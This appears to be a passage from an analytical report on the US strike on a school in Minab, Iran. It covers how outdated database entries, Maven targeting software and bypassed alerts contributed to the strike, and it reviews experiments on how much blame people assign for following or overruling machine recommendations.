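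Estimates of the death toll vary. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175. Iranian state media later counted 182 dead, 168 of them children. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) lists as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The prosecutor's count is probably the best, because it is itemised and an Iranian official had no obvious reason to go below the state media's total. The conflict monitor Airwars spent months documenting the names and ages of the dead, and its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* also puts the number of schoolchildren above 100. Of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count, 73 were boys, although many press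 reports describe a girls' school.

### An old entry in the target database

The school building once lay inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, but had been separate from it for about ten years when the missiles hit. The dates below come from satellite images described in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) and by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and from a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

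| Year | On the ground | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School and naval base share one compound | Compound probably already listed as military |
| 2015–2016 | A fence goes up and the school gets its own entrance | Entry unchanged |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth | Entry unchanged |
| 2019 | School separate from the base | An analyst notes the change in a separate tool; entry unchanged |
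| February 2026 | Lessons under way | Commanders approve the strike |

The entry belonged to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with intelligence on foreign forces. The agency had labelled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command, which ran the war, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Gizmodo. Central Command then fired on coordinates from the agency's database.

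The analyst's 2019 note never reached the people who chose targets, because the tool that held it was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder adds that at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it either. The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late.

The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the school had had its own entrance for three years and a play area for two. If the date is right, the evidence was already in the pictures, so their age is a weaker excuse than it seems, and the misleading label did more harm. Staff also looked at the building several times over the years without correcting the entry. People who expect a naval base may well mistake a walled yard for part of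 it, as the strike cell in Kabul mistook water containers for explosives.

The platform that military staff use to develop targets had shown alerts that the data might be stale and that old entries needed to be checked again. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's Zachary Cohen reports that, according to three sources, senior commanders bypassed these alerts before approving strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

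A bypassed alert is better evidence of recklessness than prosecutors had in most of the earlier cases. If anyone were charged with dereliction under Article 92, it would also make the mistake harder to defend as reasonable. A defence lawyer could answer that the alert showed only that the entry was old, not that the site was a school. If hundreds of entries carried the same alert, a commander would have learned only that some of them might be wrong.

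In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News. The US State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible.

### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data in one program. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days. The system can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and work out the fuel and weapons needed for an attack. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it also used Claude, a language model made by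 Anthropic, to scan and summarise documents at the time.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month.

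Accounts differ on the software's role in choosing those targets. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which the software mostly helps find unknown or moving targets and the model reads paperwork. The two accounts could be consistent if "suggested" means that the software pulled existing entries from the military's lists and put them in order.

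No published source establishes that Maven nominated the school. People had put the compound on a list long before, and the DIA had labelled it. Machine-nominated targets, as defined here, include those that software only ranked, so the compound would count as one if Maven then ranked it for the opening strikes, but nobody has shown that it did.

### People and old data, or too much trust in software

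In March, officials who spoke to the New York Times suspected human error and thought AI was an "unlikely" cause. The former officers and others who spoke to Albergotti explained how the error could have passed through every stage of the targeting process. The Guard compound was a "deliberate target", one chosen in advance from a list the US has compiled over decades. Central Command maintains the list, and military lawyers scrutinise it. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer-vision check, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel.

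The software in this last safeguard is good at spotting a new wall or entrance, but reviewers are supposed to use it only after they have noticed something themselves. A reviewer with an outdated file and no older picture for comparison had little reason to use it, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

Better use of computers might have saved the school. An internet search could have exposed the error, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic check against services such as Google Maps could flag sites like this one for a person to review.

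Later reports place more blame on how people used the software. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. Crust News, a small outlet openly hostile to the Trump administration, relayed that report, but O'Connor writes in Newsweek that US officials have said similar things to several media organisations.

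Bloomberg's sources probably had better information than the officials who spoke in March, before the investigator had submitted any findings. But "overreliance" could mean several things. Reviewers may have accepted a recommendation from Maven without checking it, which would be automation bias. Or they may have assumed an old entry was current because it appeared on a modern screen. Commanders could also have cut human checks because they expected software to compensate. It will be unclear which of these happened until the Pentagon publishes the findings.

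The two accounts are compatible. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI that merely copies existing military tasks can spread those errors faster, and that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* likewise concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

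Some critics think the argument about AI excuses the institution too easily. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with the strikes on the Kunduz hospital and on Zemari Ahmadi's family in Kabul, which the US called a "tragic incident" and a "tragic mistake". Both of those strikes went wrong without a system like Maven. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts.

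Shanahan's complaint makes the overreliance more understandable. A command with too few targeting specialists will welcome software that does their work in minutes, but it will also have fewer people who can tell when the software is using a bad entry.

Under military doctrine, commanders can order *target vetting*, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. This could also have caught the error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether the review included vetting.

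### An inquiry finished in spring and still unpublished

The military knew quite early what had happened. After a strike, analysts carry out a three-stage battle damage assessment. The first two stages establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what damage it did. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Staff completed the first two stages within a week, and the results indicated that the US was responsible, according to Cohen.

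President Trump said in March that, in his opinion, Iran had hit the school. On 11 March, officials disclosed a preliminary finding that American forces had hit it. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from the planners and commanders to the people who carried out the strike.

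The investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, called the inquiry "complex" and promised to make the findings public once it was done. By June, Trump had changed his account to "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," and added that nobody had done it on purpose. But Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame by early July.

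No one had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment either. Cohen's sources said that this was unprecedented for such a notable strike, and one of them attributed it to "damage control". Another US official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that Central Command had held on to the findings because the failures went back years and needed further examination.

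That explanation is plausible for a delay of some weeks, since the database entry has a long history. It does not explain why Central Command restricted the interviews to a few officers while it was still choosing targets in Iran. Those interviews might have shown the staff which kinds of entry to distrust. One of Cohen's sources also pointed out that the investigation and the third stage could have run at the same time.

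About two dozen Democratic senators wrote that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account of the findings, and lawmakers made further demands on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Trump told Fox News that month that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. He conceded that old intelligence might have led to the strike, but suggested without evidence that pictures of American missile fragments at the school could be AI-generated.

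On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) covered the same plan. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November. There is no public record of anyone involved being disciplined.

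Someone could still face a penalty despite the delay. Sixteen people received administrative penalties about six months after the Kunduz hospital strike, and commanders could already have reprimanded someone over Minab in private. But for nine months, every officer reviewing targets in the same war has seen no consequence for its worst error. The report's recommendations come too late to have affected the decisions those officers made in that time.

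### The command climate

Hegseth had spent the year before the war telling the armed forces they were too cautious. In February 2025 he dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". On 30 September he told several hundred generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that American forces would no longer fight under "stupid rules of engagement". He also moved to repeal the military's requirements for protecting civilians.

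It is hard to connect any of this directly to the strike on the school. Even an independent lawyer would have seen only a file labelled "naval base", and looser rules of engagement do not make an analyst mistake a school for a base. If the climate mattered, it probably mattered when commanders decided whether to act on the alerts. Someone would have had to argue for spending time on old entries just before the biggest operation in years, and officers had recently seen what happened to people the secretary saw as obstacles. No published testimony describes such an argument, so this link is a guess.

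The dismissal of the DIA's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, bears more directly on analysts' work. In 2025 the agency concluded that American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had not "obliterated" the programme, contrary to Trump's claim. The assessment angered Hegseth and the White House after it reached the press, and Kruse later lost his post. Cohen's sources said that senior leaders did not want a repeat after Minab. An analyst could reasonably conclude that giving an accurate but unwelcome judgement is personally riskier than leaving an old entry uncorrected.

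In the Quantico speech, Hegseth also ordered changes to personnel records so that minor or well-meant failings would not follow officers for the rest of their careers. He said that "our mistakes should not define an entire career". The reasoning is sensible up to a point, since officers who fear any blot on their record may avoid any risky decision. On its face, the policy covers both missed threats and wrongful strikes, because an officer can make either kind of error honestly.

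Forgiving both errors equally makes reviewers less cautious, however, if their superiors also want speed, because that pressure then counts for more relative to the fear of error. In the invented example, the penalties were 1 for a wrong approval (*W*) and 1.5 for a wrong rejection (*M*), and a further penalty of 0.5 for every rejection (*R*) lowered the approval threshold from 0.40 to 0.20. If a new policy halves *W* and *M* but the commander's impatience keeps *R* at 0.5, the threshold falls to (0.5 − 0.5) / 1.25, which is zero, and a purely self-interested reviewer approves everything.

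### The drone at Port Shuaiba

The day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait. It was the deadliest attack on American troops in the war. During the build-up, commanders had moved the soldiers' operations centre there from Camp Arifjan, a nearby Army base, to spread out forces that Iran might target.

The soldiers had been in bunkers since seven that morning. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced an "all clear", and they took off their helmets and other protective gear. Some twenty minutes later the drone came through the roof of their wooden-sided headquarters. Radar had not detected it and no alarm had sounded. Whoever gave the all clear had, in effect, wrongly judged that there was no threat.

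Wounded soldiers and bereaved families publicly questioned whether commanders had underestimated the danger, according to MPR News' *Soldiers and Gold Star families press Army leadership* (2026). The Army's findings, which became public on 2 December 2026, run to nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them completely blacked out. The investigators concluded that "every effort was made to prevent injury and loss of life". Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that the readable parts recommend no discipline, only commendations for the soldiers who responded to the attack. ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026) also reports that the inquiry held nobody responsible.

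Thirteen soldiers, most of them officers, gave the Associated Press a different account. They said that commanders had been warned about drones, and that two generals, John Hinson and Clint Barnes, had carried out the move although they knew the port lacked defences against drones. The generals were following orders from Central Command and from U.S. Army Central, the headquarters for Army units in the region, which also initiated the investigation. Because U.S. Army Central had helped to put the soldiers in that building, its inquiry was not well placed to find fault with the decision.

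This is much more lenient than the response to earlier attacks on American troops. Two Marine generals lost their careers after gunmen killed two marines at Camp Bastion, and four officers faced discipline after a drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22. Six soldiers died at Port Shuaiba, and officers said they had seen the danger coming. Nobody is known to have lost a career over either error in this war, which counts clearly against the claim that American officers can expect punishment for a missed threat but not for a wrongful strike.

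The Army gave relatives of the six soldiers a redacted version of its whole file, but the relatives of 156 people in Minab have received no findings. The American families can also keep pressing, and Congress could take an interest in Hinson or Barnes when either next needs its approval for a promotion.

The politics of this war may also be hiding a difference between how the military assigns blame for missed threats and for wrongful strikes. One official told Cohen that Hegseth and Cooper were under intense pressure from the White House to show that the war had gone well. Punishing generals for six American deaths or admitting fault for the school strike would have undermined that message.

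### Fear of a missed threat, or haste

Fear of missing a threat does not explain the Minab strike well. The naval base was a fixed site, so a reviewer would have taken little personal risk by holding it back for a day to look at newer pictures. The available accounts of the Port Shuaiba inquiry describe no attempt to determine whether the drone came from a site that Americans had left off their target list.

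Commanders had a better reason than reviewers to worry about missing a threat. They expected Iran to retaliate, which is why they scattered their troops, and every base they destroyed in the first hours was one fewer that Iran could use to hit back. From their position, striking a long list of targets quickly might save American lives. In a broad sense they feared missing a threat, but they mostly feared the attack itself, and would have feared it just as much in a military that never punished anyone.

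The direct testimony about motive suggests haste. CNN's two anonymous sources cited "expediency", and neither is reported to have mentioned blame. It isn't known whether they took part in the decision or only heard about it. This is still more evidence than the files contain in most cases, where the motive has to be guessed from what people did.

The haste was also partly self-imposed, because the United States chose the day the war began. If comparing a current picture of a site with its database entry takes five minutes, ten analysts could check 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. Real checks often take longer, secrecy may have limited how many people could see the list, and targeting staff were scarce. But this estimate suggests that a military that had been compiling the list for decades could have done a basic check of the first day's targets.

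There was probably less time to check each target later in the campaign. The same ten analysts would have needed about two weeks of eight-hour days to check the 13,000 targets struck in the first month. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses such systems to produce as many targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review them. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list was mostly exhausted. A command that measures progress by the number of sites struck always has a reason to treat each rejected target as a loss, even when nobody fears an attack from that site.

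Trust in the database may be enough to explain the reviewers' part, without any pressure on them, much as belief in Lavender's 90% accuracy figure could be in Gaza. Even if 95% of entries are correct, about fifty of every 1,000 sites are wrong. No reviewer has to see that total, because each file looks safe enough on its own.

If the platform recorded who bypassed its alerts and for which targets, those records could help distinguish between these explanations. Commanders who feared Iranian attacks would probably have bypassed the alerts more readily for missile launchers and drone bases than for warehouses and offices, where a day's delay would have done little harm. If they bypassed them equally for all targets, haste is the better explanation. The investigators who interviewed the people involved in the strike may already have the answer, but Central Command has not released their findings.

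## Experiments on blame for overruling a machine

Records of real strikes rarely show what would have happened to a reviewer who rejected a machine's nomination and turned out to be wrong. Experimenters can study this question directly by giving people versions of a story that differ in one detail and comparing how much blame each version attracts. Most participants have been members of the public, and most of the stories concern medicine, so the results are better evidence of how people assign blame in general than of how a military investigator would.

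### A pilot who cancels a strike

The story closest to a targeting decision comes from the film *Eye in the Sky*. A drone crew is about to fire a missile at terrorists preparing a suicide bombing when the pilot notices a child entering the blast zone. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz gave versions of this story to 720 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. In these versions, military and legal commanders had approved the strike. Some people read about a human pilot and others about an autonomous drone or an AI program, and the pilot or machine either launched the missile or canceled the strike.

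Most participants accepted either decision. Of those who read about the pilot, 26% thought it morally wrong to cancel the strike and 15% thought it wrong to launch it. For the machines, 20% objected to cancelling and 28% to launching. Participants also rated blame from 0 to 100. After adjustment for differences common to all versions, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, while the machines received 7.2 points less. In a second study, of 549 people, these differences were both 9.6 points, in the same directions.

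The results for the pilot are more reliable than those for the machines, because the researchers excluded anyone who denied that a machine could make a moral decision. This removed 29% of the people who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone.

Malle and colleagues think the chain of command explains the difference. A pilot can justify launching by saying that his commanders approved the strike, but cancelling goes against them. People may see a machine as less bound by its superiors. The researchers ruled out the alternative that people expect more of a human, because about 80% or more of participants thought the missile should be launched whether a human or a machine was deciding.

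They tested their explanation in a third study, of 556 people, by having the commanders give the pilot full authority to decide. The ordinary pilot received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching. For the pilot with full authority, the gap was 8.5 points. The reduction fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so it is only suggestive. If it holds up, how much blame a reviewer risks by refusing depends partly on whether superiors have said in advance that the reviewer has the authority to refuse.

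This supports the idea that refusing to strike can be riskier for one's reputation than going along. But the pilot in the story overrules people, not a machine. The targets are also real terrorists, so a launch would not be a wrongful strike as defined here, even if the child died. Most participants wanted the missile launched, so they may have blamed the pilot for cancelling mainly because they thought it was the wrong choice. If the intelligence in the story were uncertain, the result might well be the opposite.

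### Radiologists who dismiss a flag

A proposal from software can affect a reviewer in three ways. The stored flag makes a rejection traceable, because investigators can later see that someone dismissed the target before it attacked. It also makes an approval defensible, because the reviewer can point to the system's recommendation. And it may change what the reviewer believes about the target. All three make the reviewer more willing to approve, but the first two work through blame, while the third would influence even a reviewer whose career was not at risk.

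Radiology is a fairly close comparison. Software marks a scan as abnormal, and a doctor agrees or dismisses the mark. Dismissing a correct mark is the medical equivalent of missing a threat. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, so a patient's lawyer could find out that the radiologist had seen a warning.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and one who had missed a chest abnormality. In the second case, the error delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. The researchers varied whether an AI was involved, whether it had found the problem, and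 whether jurors learned how often it made mistakes.

In 2026 some of the same researchers tested the brain bleed case again with 282 new participants, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. This time the AI always flagged the scan correctly. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read the scan first without the AI and again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

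| Version of the brain-bleed case | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| **2025 experiment** | |
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it; jurors knew how often it wrongly clears scans | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| **2026 experiment** | |
| AI flagged it; one reading, after the flag | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
| AI flagged it; one reading before the flag and one after | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

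The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. In the 2025 experiment, a correct flag from the AI raised the share of jurors who found against the radiologist by almost 20 percentage points, while an AI that made the same mistake lowered it by only about six. Jurors penalised disagreement with the AI more than they excused agreement with it, unless they knew its error rate.

Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic" that gets everything right. He says jurors who knew the AI's error rates had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted it. The equivalent in a military inquiry would be to tell the investigating officer how many of the system's other nominations had been wrong.

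These figures allow a rough estimate of how harsher judgement alone could affect a reviewer. If a flag made punishment a third more likely, as it did a verdict for the patient, the approval threshold in the invented example would fall from 0.40 to 0.33. Better logging, which made attacks easier to trace, lowered it to 0.14. A stored flag may therefore matter more because it leads people to the reviewer than because it makes them judge more severely. The juror experiment could not test this, because in every story the patient had already identified and sued the radiologist.

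The independent first reading removed nearly all of the extra blame. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the share of jurors siding with the patient was then about the same as when no AI was involved. The researchers did not investigate why. Jurors may have respected an opinion the radiologist formed without help, or may just have thought that two looks showed more care than one. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the radiologist who read independently also read twice.

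An equivalent for targeting would be for a reviewer to study the intelligence and record a judgement before seeing the software's score. The officers who described Lavender started from a name the machine had already marked, so they would have had no earlier judgement of their own to show an investigator.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird thinks this gives radiologists an incentive to go along with the software and order more tests, which cost patients money and cause them discomfort and anxiety. This is nearly the same as the hypothesis about target reviewers. But a radiologist who defers to a false alarm can usually find out from the next test that it was false, whereas a reviewer cannot undo a strike on the wrong house. Many people will hesitate to approve a strike for that reason, however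 much blame they expect for refusing.

Neither experiment had jurors judge a radiologist who had accepted a false alarm and harmed a patient as a result. The experiments therefore provide evidence about *M*, the personal penalty for a wrong rejection, but almost none about *W*, the penalty for a wrong approval.

### When the doctor accepts bad advice

Experiments on chemotherapy cover both errors, because the patient is harmed whether the doctor accepts or rejects the machine's advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 survey of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. In the story they read, a hospital's AI system recommends either the usual dose of a drug for ovarian cancer or five times that dose, and the doctor gives one of the two. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could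 have made that decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They surveyed Americans in 2023 and questioned German adults and German physicians.

| Dose the AI recommended | Dose the doctor gave | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 5.77 | 5.45 |
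| Unusual | Usual | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Usual | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 |

The largest gap is between accepting advice to give the usual dose (5.77) and rejecting it (3.87), but a doctor who rejects that advice also departs from normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. In 2020, the AI's agreement was a better defence than following normal practice. It raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the usual dose raised it by only 0.68 points.

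By 2023 the AI's support helped an American doctor by only 0.42 points. Tobia and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that accepting AI advice would become a stronger defence as the technology became more common. The two surveys used different panels and question wording, so public opinion may have changed less than the results did. Still, an estimate of this defence's strength based on the 2020 survey alone will probably be too high.

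Of the participants in these studies, the German physicians most closely resemble military investigators, because they were judging a member of their own profession and imagined themselves as the expert in a malpractice case. The 248 physicians in the final analysis rated the doctor who accepted advice to give the usual dose at 6.03 and the one who rejected it at 5.31. Expertise evidently does not remove the preference for doctors who follow the machine's advice. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, however, all the groups that Tacconelli and colleagues surveyed judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable.

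Courts-martial and administrative investigations also judge whether a mistake was reasonable. If investigators reason like these participants, a recommendation from the targeting system will help an officer who approved the wrong target. It will help most in a headquarters where approving nominations is routine, because the officer can appeal to both the machine and normal practice. Where staff regularly reject nominations, that practice would protect an officer who rejects one. Every version of the story included the AI, so the experiments cannot show how much of the difference comes from less blame for agreeing with it and how much from more blame for disagreeing.

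An organisation may also blame the operator to protect the machine. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight and concluded from other research that people cannot reliably provide such oversight. He argues that the policies let vendors and agencies shift accountability for an algorithm's errors onto low-level staff. A reviewer who expects to be blamed for the system's errors would get little reassurance from its recommendation and might become stricter. The published accounts of Lavender and of the Minab strike do not report any reviewer being blamed in this way.

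Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that users of military software may lose their sense of responsibility if they feel that the computer is making the decision. A recommendation could then make them less restrained by conscience as well as less afraid of punishment. This is an argument about design, not an experimental result.

### Bail judges and a recommendation they already understood

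Mock jurors can show how much blame an official would receive, but not whether the official would act differently because of it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied real decisions by judges in Kentucky, who decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant must put up money to leave jail. Albright calls release without that condition "lenient bail." Cofone and Strandburg observed that, in such decisions, people notice a mistaken release but rarely a mistaken detention.

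Kentucky used a checklist to score each defendant from 0 to 24 and sorted the scores into low, moderate and high risk. An official could mention the risk level when presenting the case to the judge by telephone. In June 2011 a new law kept the scoring the same but added a recommendation of lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

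This change makes it possible to test whether recommendations affect judges only by informing them or also by protecting them from blame. The recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant they already knew was at moderate risk. If recommendations work only by informing people, these judges' decisions should not have changed. If judges fear blame, they should have become more lenient, because they could now say they had followed the state's advice.

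Albright analysed about 131,000 cases, using high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation, as a comparison group. Judges' lenient bail decisions rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that rise could have come from new information, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already considered it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright found that the recommendation alone increased lenient bail by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

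Albright also looked at people facing minor charges with no risk factors. Any judge could see they were low-risk, so the label could hardly have added any information. Their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

These findings are good evidence that officials respond to a machine for reasons besides trust in its predictions, but weaker evidence that they fear blame. Albright did not measure what judges feared or what happened to those who made mistakes. The recommendation was part of a statute, and judges may have followed it because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Some may have preferred not to explain themselves by telephone, even briefly. In another version of the abstract, Albright attributes the effect to a change in the cost of certain decisions, which is consistent with all of these motives.

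Kentucky's recommendation encouraged judges to release more people, and so to accept a greater risk of the error that makes the news. Critics of targeting software fear a push in the opposite direction. If the explanation based on blame is right, a recommendation protects officials who follow it, whichever decision it supports. A system that only nominates people to attack would then protect a reviewer who approves, but one that could also advise leaving a person alone might protect a reviewer who refuses.

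Albright's examples of officials who went against a warning are anecdotes. People called for a Milwaukee prosecutor's removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. A school therapist wondered how anyone could see a high-risk warning and "just" let the person go.

There is also some systematic evidence that a notorious missed threat affects later decisions. Albright cites a finding by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang that judges became harsher after the arrest of an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, even though the new defendants were no more dangerous than before. The judges may have feared public anger, or the crime may have made such outcomes seem more likely to them. The strike cell in Kabul could have been affected in either way three days after the bombing at Abbey Gate.

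### Accountability can make people check the machine

If blame pushed people only towards agreement with a machine, making them accountable should increase automation bias. Some experiments show the reverse.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how strong the bias can be when little is at stake. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task, half of them with a computer that gave them instructions. The researchers had told those students that the computer sometimes made mistakes but that their gauges and other instruments never did. Six times, the computer gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Those students followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

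The students underrated the computer, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They followed it anyway, perhaps because watching the instruments took effort. A reviewer may likewise approve a doubtful nomination without fearing blame or thinking the software especially good. Students who had the computer also did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Any remedy that made people ignore such a system would therefore cause new errors.

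In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation errors. People who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors. It therefore matters what people have to answer for. A targeting officer who must explain each wrong judgement has a reason to check the file, but one who must explain only a low number of strikes has a reason to skip the checks.

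*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result in a simulated combat task. Fifty-two students identified targets with the help of software that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable software made more errors, but making the students accountable eliminated that difference. This experiment's task is the most like a reviewer's of all the accountability experiments, though the participants faced no real danger and had no careers at stake.

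Professionals may respond differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights and found that holding them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been the more careful pilots. Still, the result suggests that another layer of review would do little for experienced officers unless it changed how they saw their own job.

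There is little evidence on blame for overruling a machine. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation, and in both the researcher was present as an authority figure. Wilkins then told 20 people that they would face an interview after a computer game and told another 20 that nobody was collecting data. The two groups' scores differed significantly, so accountability may affect performance even without a supervisor in the room.

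Wilkins also reports earlier research showing that accountability improves thinking most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know the views of the person they will answer to. The second condition is usually missing in a targeting headquarters, where reviewers tend to know what the commander wants. A reviewer who expects to explain a decision to a superior impatient for more strikes can make that conversation easier by approving the target. The same reviewer might check more carefully before answering to an inspector whose opinion was unknown.

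These experiments count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which more blame leads to more approvals. None of them tested the version about unequal blame, because none made participants answer only for missed enemies or only for mistaken shots. An experimenter could do that quite easily with the combat task, by penalising half of the participants for missed enemies and the other half for mistaken shots.

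### Cadets who kept their first answer

The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, in which people follow their own judgement over a machine's advice, even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable. Reviewers who lean towards aversion may reject many good nominations despite the risk of blame.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who were 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong.

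In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong AI advice alone, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

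The adviser's reported testing affected the cadets more than whether it was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. AI and human advisers had nearly the same effect. These results concern changes in belief, not blame. They also show how much could depend on a unit's official accuracy figure, such as the 90% that Israeli officers reportedly heard for Lavender.

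Cadets and the public both seemed far more inclined to reject good AI advice than to accept bad advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public did so in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, though they note that some people may have been confident in their first answer.

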